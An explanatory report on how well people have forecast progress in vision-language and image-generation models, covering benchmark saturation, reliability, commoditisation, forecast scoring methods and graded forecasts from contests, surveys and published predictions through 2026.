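# Forecasting multimodal AI one to two years ahead: which visual skills become cheap and which stay unsolved

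## What cheap, solved and unsolved mean, and how forecasts are scored

A vision-language model takes text and images, and often video, and answers in text. For example, someone can photograph a fuse box and ask which switch controls the kitchen. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters have tried many times to predict which skills of these models would become cheap within a year or two and which would stay unsolved. Some of these forecasts are hard to grade because "solved" has several meanings and nobody chose one in advance.

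### From picture to answer

According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the usual design joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers representing the patch's contents. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models use this design. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), their projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single token, the unit that a language model processes, so a picture takes a quarter as many tokens.

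The language model is by far the largest part. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, took GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an encoder with 400 million. They left both unchanged and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. That was enough to give the language model some use of pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images, the combination scored 56.8%. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.)

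When the images were withheld, the score fell only to 42.3%, still far above the 12.2% expected from random guessing. The images therefore added 14.5 points, and general knowledge and clues in the wording supplied the rest. On the related benchmark MMMU, images raised the accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the numbers appeared only in the images, but they did not raise the art score at all. In the interview *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (Scallan, 2026), Aishwarya Agrawal, a computer scientist who helped create an early benchmark of questions about photographs, recalls that models of that time often ignored the image and answered from patterns in the dataset's language. Anyone who forecasts a score on an image benchmark is therefore also forecasting language skill, and sometimes mostly language skill.

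The best-known forecasts concern grounding, attributes and reading human expressions. Grounding means linking words to the exact place in an image or on a screen that they refer to. For example, a program that books a train ticket has to find the coordinates of the "Pay now" button. Attributes are properties such as colour and position, and the hard part is attribute binding, which means assigning each property to the right object when several are present. An image generator asked for a red cup on a blue plate should not produce a blue cup on a red plate. Reading human expressions means judging from a face, for example, whether a smile is amused or merely polite.

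Driving requires continuous perception. It also involves a long tail of situations, such as a mattress lying on the motorway, that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Training images have a long tail too. The Qwen Team note that prominent things appear often and are well labelled, while most things in the world are rare in the data.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone might say "AI can read labels now" about an app that reads food labels aloud to blind users. They might mean that the best models score near the maximum on a label-reading benchmark (saturation), that the app is right often enough for someone with a nut allergy to depend on it (reliability), that half a dozen companies sell label reading for next to nothing (commoditisation), or that the app is available to the public (deployment). Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

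A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation statistically. The leading models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the leaders are level but well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation. The distinction matters to forecasters because a new method can start scores rising again on a stagnant benchmark.

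Akhtar and colleagues' index takes the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divides it by the statistical error of that gap to get a ratio R, and computes exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two models tie. If the best model scores 94% and the fifth 90% on 400 questions, the index is 0.80, which counts as high saturation. This value depends on treating the 400 questions as 20, their square root, which the index does so that huge test sets don't dominate the analysis. With all 400 counted, the index would be about 0.01. In their sensitivity check, counting every question largely preserves the ranking of benchmarks but leaves only 18% of them in the same saturation band.

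Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, using the index's standard setting. All 60 were text benchmarks, and some of the 29 may be stagnant, since the index measures only how close the leading models are to each other. They add that saturation does mean a task is solved if the benchmark was a valid measure of it.

Reliability in use is different from average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and the severity of the harm when something goes wrong. Its consistency measure gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. A model that always fails the same fifth of the tasks and always completes the others scores 1,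 while a model that succeeds on every task four times in five scores 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first.

Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. They tested agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The lag may be larger or smaller for a model that answers questions about photographs.

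A skill is commoditised when several suppliers offer it at similar quality and low price, including as freely downloadable models. Four checks make this usable:

- Suppliers: at least three independent ones, with scores within a few points of each other on a test of that particular skill.
- Price per image: if a picture becomes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, processing it costs a tenth of a cent, plus the price of the answer. The figure to set beside this is what a person would charge for the same work.
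- Open-weight models: an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and at least one should equal the paid services. Qwen3-VL, for instance, comes in sizes from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters.
- Hardware: the skill runs on a laptop or a phone, where no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service.

A skill doesn't need to run on a phone to count as commoditised, but an open-weight model should match the paid ones. That may not take long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found from data up to August 2025 that open models running on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that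 the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Both findings concern text, and evidence about one skill does not carry over to another. The investor Tunguz wrote that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. The accompanying chart showed scores on a programming test, which do not measure how well Gemma reads a label.

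A skill is "unsolved" for a given use when it fails more often than is acceptable for that use. Mislabelling one holiday picture in fifty is acceptable in a photo album, but getting one allergen in fifty wrong could put a user in hospital. Safety engineers write such limits down. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard, SIL 4, that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. No benchmark of a few hundred pictures can confirm rates this low.

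The same skill can therefore be solved for one use and unsolved for another. Agrawal tells Scallan that basic perception skills "have been mastered". That is fair for ordinary questions about ordinary photographs, but it doesn't establish whether a car can drive itself.

Deployment depends on more than skill. A company can ship an unreliable product if a person checks its output, if the company restricts where it operates, or if the company accepts the failures. For example, Rabanser and colleagues list several incidents, including one in which New York City's government deployed a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A reliable system may also go unused because it lacks a permit or a customer, so forecasting a launch date partly involves forecasting regulators' decisions and budgets.

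### Four ways to make a forecast

Trend extrapolation extends a measured rate of improvement into the future. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose between two models' answers. A major advantage of this kind of method is that forecasters can test it on past data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted theirs to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. Typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across six variants, and were about 10 points for the variant they went on to use.

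A forecast depends on which series of past results one extends. One set of forecasts for January 2026 had models solving 54% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified in a plain set-up and 87% in the best-tuned set-ups.

Trends can also change speed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general capability index has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the slower trend would have missed more than half of the progress. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their own forecasts might be too cautious because they had not accounted for models that use more computing on each answer.

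When no series of measurements exists, forecasters can survey experts. Surveys are quick and can cover skills that have no benchmark, but their answers are not very stable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before.

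A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. In a standing panel of AI experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The wording of a question can also change forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a survey on existential risk in which a change of wording moved the respondents' estimate by a factor of 750,000. That survey asked about a very small probability, and people have little feel for such numbers. Wording should matter less for a question about next year's benchmark score.

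Forecasting contests ask many people the same dated questions and score the answers, often offering prize money. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned several rounds of AI forecasts, thinks this format changes how experts behave. In his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), experts' formal forecasts did fairly well, whereas the informal guesses he had heard from experts a year earlier had been much too low, a difference he attributes partly to the greater effort experts put into formal forecasts.

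A forecasting contest depends on resolution, which means settling each question by a rule fixed in advance. Readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether a score of 84.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, should count, because the model had been allowed to run code. One reader found nothing in the question text that ruled this out. Another replied that the questions assumed no calculator, and that someone had stated this in a comment in early 2022. To avoid such disputes, contest organisers prefer questions with clear answers, so they ask many about benchmark scores and few about reliability.

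A good record on short-run questions doesn't show that someone's views of the distant future are reliable, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

A bet is a forecasting contest in which two people take opposite sides of one statement. Because money or reputation is at stake, they have a strong reason to agree on exact terms and a judge. The odds indicate how confident they are, since someone who risks $100 to win $25 should think they are at least 80% likely to win. But a single yes-or-no result can't show whether the winner had good judgement or was lucky. Bets are also a poor sample of the questions in a field, because people bet on the statements they disagree about.

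### Scoring the answers

The common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the same person had said 95% to sound decisive, the average would be 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025, or about 0.18, which is worse. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this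 property a proper scoring rule. Averages from different sets of questions are not comparable, because anyone can earn a low score on questions with obvious answers.

To forecast a quantity, such as a benchmark score at the end of next year, forecasters usually give a credible interval, the range in which they expect the result to fall with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain their results. About eighteen of twenty 90% intervals should do so, and if only twelve do, the forecaster was overconfident. Steinhardt finds that most beginners make this mistake, underestimating how wide a 95% interval has to be. Coverage cannot be the only test, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the score but is useless.

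A score based on only a few forecasts is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded five personal forecasts and found three results inside the interval and two far above the forecast. If these had been well-calibrated 90% intervals on unrelated questions, two or more misses would occur about 8% of the time, which is only suggestive. But the questions were related, because one new training method can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so several misses may reflect a single mistake.

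A finer check is to record where each result fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. If the forecaster is unbiased, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used this check on all the resolved questions in one contest and found no sign of bias. Separating the questions by type showed that errors had cancelled out, because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

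Percentages are also a bad scale for extrapolation, because a score cannot rise in a straight line past 100%. Converting each score s, written as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), removes this limit. A score of 50% becomes 0, scores near 0% become large negative numbers, and scores near 100% become large positive ones. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% (−3.89 to −3.18) is as large as a rise from 50% to 67% (0 to 0.71), although the first is easier to dismiss as noise. Todd says those forecasts were too low partly because forecasters failed to appreciate how large such early steps are.

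*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the log-odds of benchmark scores to rise in straight lines over time. It assumes that an AI model with capability C scores s = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α describes how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. This is equivalent to ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D), so if capability grows at a steady pace, the log-odds on every benchmark do too. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks without using any dates, and the estimated capability of the leading models still rose in a roughly straight line over time. They assumed the S-shape because past scores look like that.

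The choice of scale makes a real difference within a year or two. Take an invented benchmark on which the best model scores 10% in the first year and 25% in the second:

| Year | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 (measured) | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 75% |
| 5 | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | 85% | 96% |
| 7 | 100% | 99% |
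| 8 | 115% | 99.6% |

Applying this to real scores requires some adjustments. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing gives 25%, and if 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model gets about 95%. Zero log-odds should then correspond to the halfway point, 60%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) raises scores below 0.5% to 0.5% and lowers those above 99.5% to 99.5%. The hardest case is a new benchmark on which every model scores near zero, because points on the flat early part of the curve hardly constrain where the steep part begins. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

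They also found that a single capability number predicts scores on some tests better than on others. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Google's Gemini models scored above the prediction and several of Anthropic's Claude models below it. A forecaster predicting one visual skill should therefore prefer past results for that skill, where they exist, to the general trend.

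## Scored forecasts of image and video skills, 2016 to 2026

Few people have published forecasts of a particular visual skill and then checked them. Most of the checked forecasts come from contests and surveys about AI in general. The most detailed are from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Two of the contest's four benchmarks tested vision and one tested mathematics, so the same people forecast both under the same rules.

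### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's group commissioned six forecasting questions, according to his blog post *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Bounded Regret, 2021). Two were geopolitical, and the other four each covered one benchmark. For each benchmark, forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any model would have reached by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four dates, or about $20 per person for each benchmark and date.

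The text benchmarks were MATH, the set of competition problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

Something Something v2 contains short clips of people doing simple things with everyday objects. For each clip, the model picks a description, such as "pushing something from left to right", from a fixed list. The descriptions don't name the object, so recognising a cup helps little and the model has to follow the movement.

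CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and lorries. The contest used an adversarial version, in which an attack program alters each photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to easily notice, trying to make the model choose the wrong class. The score is the share of photographs that the model still labels correctly.

The table compares the forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 with the results. The last column gives the error in log-odds, so that readers can compare a miss near 10% with one near 70%.

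| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

Both visual results fell inside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, though some way from the centre, while both text results fell outside. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which models did worse than expected. Steinhardt found that somewhat worrying, because resistance to attack is a safety property and was improving more slowly than capabilities.

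The error on MATH was due largely to timing. The best score was about 7% until Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. Google made the announcement on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Had it waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7%, the contest's most famous underestimate, would have been about 6 points too high. The same forecasters' prediction for the following year was still far too low. They expected 21% by June 2023, and the result was 69.6%.

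### Narrow intervals and later rounds

Hypermind's interface limited the distributions forecasters could enter. It capped the width on some questions and did not allow two separate peaks. That matters for a benchmark like MATH in 2021, where a sensible forecast might have put most of the probability near 10% and the rest on much higher scores, in case someone found a better method.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval. But he thought the MATH result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if he had been free to choose any distribution.

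Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using a tool that didn't cap the width of their forecasts. The score that Minerva reached in 2022 was at roughly the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026. So the low pay and clumsy interface explain some of the overconfidence, but well-paid forecasters with better software also underestimated progress. The results for the two visual benchmarks landed inside the forecast intervals, even though the cap may have made those intervals artificially narrow.

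The next round of forecasts, for June 2023, closed on 14 August 2022. On MATH, the 69.6% result fell within Hypermind's range. On MMLU, Hypermind's median was 72.5% when Steinhardt publicly criticised it as too low, noting that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside the predicted distribution. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranks Hypermind last of the five groups he compares. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt.

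A participant who replied to that post again blamed the interface, adding that Hypermind displayed the current best score beside each question, which probably drew ill-informed forecasters towards that number. Someone who sees 7% and knows little else is more likely to forecast 12% than 50%. The participant also asked whether the poor 2023 forecasts included old ones that nobody had updated.

In his own forecasts for 2023, Steinhardt listed ways the MATH score might rise, such as a larger model or better use of step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. The actual score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. He had the main factors roughly right, although he forgot that a new model would also have more training data. He could not easily have made such a list in 2021, when there were only a couple of weak results to start from.

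That second review covers only MATH and MMLU, so Steinhardt's published assessments of the visual benchmark forecasts cover only June 2022. The final round was due in June 2025. In 2021, forecasters expected 52% on MATH by then, which Steinhardt found startlingly high at the time. By 2025, a model had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset. The parallel Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025 with 60 forecasters. Its page lists it as awaiting resolution, scheduled for 29 August 2025.

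### Image benchmarks on Metaculus

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. The resulting AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions on benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of papers and company finances, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved, and forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

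Prieto lists the best scores on benchmarks that combine text and images among the biggest surprises. This is the most direct evidence that visual progress is not easy to predict. Prieto also checked whether a paper published just before the deadline had overturned any results, as happened on MATH, and found no such case among the tournament's worst forecasts.

The tournament's forecasters did not do well overall. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which a flat distribution over the whole permitted range gets zero and higher is better. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts did worse than the flat distribution. Prieto can't tell whether the questions were harder than usual or people put less work into them. Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead people were forecasting or how many people answered a question, although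 every question had at least 25 forecasters, and adding more may help little.

Forecasters did better in an earlier Metaculus series. The group, a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts, had an average score of 1.77 on 11 numerical questions and showed no bias. Eleven questions are too few to divide into visual and non-visual ones.

In December 2020, for example, Metaculus opened a question about the best top-1 accuracy any model would reach on ImageNet. It drew 78 forecasters and covers several dates, the last of which is due to resolve on 13 December 2026. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the model's first choice of category is correct. The benchmark was already a decade old in 2020, so a forecaster could look up years of past scores. But a correct forecast would not show whether models would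 soon be able to find a button on a screen or avoid mixing up the colours of two cups.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not it wanted to.

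In February 2023 one scorer judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' median forecasts implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5, and 0.29 if they had divided each by 1.5. When the scorer shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of the order of the milestones.

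Three of the tasks were clearly visual. The table lists them with two mathematical tasks, using the scorer's short labels. The numbers are years after 2016.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Judged met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly group unseen objects | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| One-shot image labelling | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | No |
| Generate video from a photograph | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
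| Win the Putnam maths competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

The visual forecasts score badly, though they look respectable in the table. The scorer allowed 5.5 years and rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, which gives 50% for grouping objects and 10% for each of the others. The Brier scores are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.81, and their average of 0.36 is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. Rounding down is harsh on the researchers, since 5.5 years falls between their stated dates. Straight-line interpolation gives 70%, 21% and 14%, and an average score of 0.29. Most of the error comes from the video task, which AI systems could do well before the forecast's median date of 2026.

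On the same rule, the two mathematical forecasts score 0.01 each, close to perfect. But their medians were 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for theorems, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. In February 2023 the researchers looked like better judges of mathematics than of vision. Less than four years later they look like better judges of vision, because their visual medians were off by a few years and their theorem median looks wrong by decades. Scoring forecasts at a single date gives good marks to anyone who correctly predicted that a skill would not arrive by then, however wrong their expected arrival date.

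The verdicts are open to argument. The researchers had given AI a 90% chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds within six years. The scorer marked this as not met, mostly because no serious lab had tried, although the survey question was about what a lab could do. Readers persuaded the scorer to reverse two other verdicts, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The same problem could affect one-shot image labelling, where a model sees one labelled picture of a new object and must then recognise it elsewhere.

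Wording affects the forecasts too. Respondents gave a median of ten years for when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, but put the probability of it happening within ten years at 27.5%. In the scorer's sample of ten tasks, asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three. The video task was one of those three, so at least that forecast doesn't seem to be a product of the phrasing.

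Repeats of the survey make the 2016 result less convincing. In 2022 the median researcher still thought several tasks were some years away, although the scorer considered them already done. Researchers who are unaware of existing systems are poorly placed to forecast the next ones, so the good score for 2016 may have been partly luck.

AI Impacts put the same kind of question to more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd highlights one item, solving an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the survey was conducted and nearly 28 years before the median estimate. The item covers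 only mathematics, so it doesn't show that the same researchers were equally far out on images.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

State of AI Report (2026), the latest edition of an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the following twelve months, as every edition has since 2018. The editors have graded 69 of their own predictions over the years, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

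Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the success rate is 45% if partial hits get half credit and 20% if they get none. The editors acknowledge that readers should be suspicious of partial hits, and they publish a reason for each verdict. More fundamentally, the predictions carry no probabilities. A success rate of 57% would be impressive for events the editors thought 30% likely, but poor for events they thought 90% likely.

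Timing caused many of the misses. In 2023, for example, the editors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked it as a miss, but it happened later. Counting half credit, they scored 63% on 16 predictions about research and 38% on four each about investment and geopolitics, with no separate category for vision.

One of their best predictions, made in 2020, was that attention-based networks would move from language to computer vision and achieve state-of-the-art results there. Attention lets a network weigh every part of its input against every other part, however far apart they are. Until then the leading image models had been convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and combine what they find step by step. Google's Vision Transformer paper then showed that a network built only on attention could match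 or beat the best convolutional networks at classifying images. The network cuts each picture into patches, as the image encoders in today's vision-language models usually do.

State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts this forecast as probably the most consequential of its predictions, and notes that it came before Google's paper. The forecast was about a method, so it didn't require guessing a score, and attention already dominated language processing, which was a reason to expect it elsewhere. It was also easy to satisfy, since one record on one benchmark would have been enough. Still, someone who took it seriously in 2020 would have had a better idea of how vision models would develop than someone with an accurate forecast of the ImageNet score.

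In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, two in each of five areas. In each area, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one.

Her video tasks concern making video, which is a different skill from understanding it. Both begin with a one-paragraph prompt:

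- 80%: a four-minute video with at least two characters, a series of somewhat coherent plot events and no glaring visual faults.
- 20%: a film of more than ten minutes that Cotra, who is not a film buff, could not easily tell from the short films shown at festivals.

A model that can make the festival film can almost certainly make the four-minute video too. If so, the forecasts of 20% for the film and 80% for the video imply a one in four chance that a model able to make the video can also make the film. By August, Cotra thought the two tasks she had chosen were too similar in difficulty, since keeping four minutes coherent may be most of the challenge of making ten.

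Cotra reviewed all ten predictions on Planned Obsolescence (2026), as of 13 August, using two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the checking. Several start-ups were advertising products that seemed to do exactly the four-minute task, and Fable at first rated the task as achieved. When Cotra pressed for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She concluded that nobody had met the target but that it was on track to be met by the end of the year. She would not have been very surprised to see the ten-minute film by then too.

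AI did much better at mathematics than she forecast. She gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July several systems got full marks on the whole exam. She gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal from scratch. She considers this prediction met in spirit because AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open research questions. Critics doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write such a paper.

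The video predictions resolve on 31 December 2026. If AI can make the short video but not the film, each prediction earns a Brier score of 0.04. If it can make both, the average score is 0.34, and Cotra will have been too cautious about video as well. The result could be disputed because "somewhat coherent" has no fixed meaning and she set no exact limit on how much computing the model may use.

### Is vision easier to forecast than mathematics?

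In October 2026 Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

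The evidence behind this is hardly visual, since none of the following measures tests how well a model interprets a picture. Todd had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models passed 50% a year early. He also considers forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the share of work that people do with AI, and the revenue of AI companies, all of which were too low.

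By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* finds that the predictions about 2025 it evaluated mostly overestimated AI, and warns that people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results of the AI Digest survey, in which Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were also too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she had answered. Whether forecasters underestimate progress therefore depends a good deal on which forecasters and questions one collects.

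Some evidence suggests that visual progress is more predictable than mathematical progress. In the Hypermind contest, forecasts missed by 2 to 4 points on the visual benchmarks and by 38 points on MATH. The 2016 researchers were off by years on video and by decades on theorems. Cotra's video forecasts are roughly on track, but AI has progressed faster in mathematics than she forecast.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The Hypermind contest scored only four benchmarks for June 2022. If a benchmark's subject had no effect on the size of the error, the two visual ones would still have the two smallest errors one time in six. The other cases are not independent of each other, because the same burst of mathematical progress in 2025 and 2026 made the forecasts by the researchers, by Todd and by Cotra inaccurate. Prieto's finding about image benchmarks and the early arrival of the video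 milestone from 2016 both contradict the claim.

The comparison is also unfair to mathematics. MATH was a few months old when forecasters first saw it, and the best model scored 6.9%. Scores that close to the bottom of the scale are the hardest to extrapolate. Adversarial CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2 were years old and already had scores in the middle of the range. FrontierMath was also new, and its score jumped less than two months after it came out.

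The same thing happens outside mathematics. One reader of Steinhardt's results recalled LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro also started low and exceeded the forecasts. But MATH became fairly predictable for a time. After Minerva's results showed what was possible, Metaculus and Steinhardt both forecast the next year's score well. A benchmark's age and score level seem to explain the forecast errors at least as well as its subject does.

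The choice of questions also limits the comparison. Contest organisers favour benchmarks with a public record of scores, which for vision in 2021 meant classification, or picking a label from a fixed list. Neither of Hypermind's visual benchmarks required a model to answer a question about a photograph in its own words, which is what people now use vision-language models for. Forecasters may have been good at predicting slow progress on existing tasks, but the appearance of new tasks was the more important change.

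The Hypermind results suggest that a one-year forecast may be off by only a few points for a visual benchmark with several years of scores in the middle of the range, though two cases are weak evidence. For a new visual benchmark on which models score 5%, forecasters should allow a real chance that the score will be 50% a year later, as they should have done for MATH in 2021.

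## Attributes: the bet on pictures that match their descriptions

None of the contests above tested attribute binding, such as keeping track of which cup is which colour. A well-documented forecast about it comes from a small private bet that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made in June 2022 with a reader who goes by Vitor. They bet on image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. An image generator needs much the same skill as a vision-language model, applied in the opposite direction, and anyone can see its mistakes.

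### Why early models mixed up colours and shapes

The four content words in "a red sphere on a blue cube" also fit a blue sphere on a red cube, a red cube on a blue sphere and a blue cube on a red sphere. A model that tracks only which words appear can't tell which of these four scenes the writer meant.

Alexander gave a longer version of this phrase, with a yellow pyramid and a green table added, to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator from spring 2022. He writes in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that most of the colours and shapes appeared, and that the sphere even ended up on the cube more often than chance would predict. But the model couldn't put everything together as described. The ability to work out what a phrase means from its words and the way they are combined is called compositionality. Attribute binding is the part of it that concerns properties.

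Much of the trouble came from how these models learned to connect text with pictures. DALL-E 2 relied on a model that OpenAI had trained by contrastive learning. This model turns each picture and each caption in a batch of captioned pictures into a single vector, then computes a score s(i, j) for how well picture i fits caption j. For each picture i, training reduces the loss −ln(e^s(i, i) / Σ e^s(i, j)), where the sum runs over all captions j in the batch. The loss is near zero when the true caption scores far above the others.

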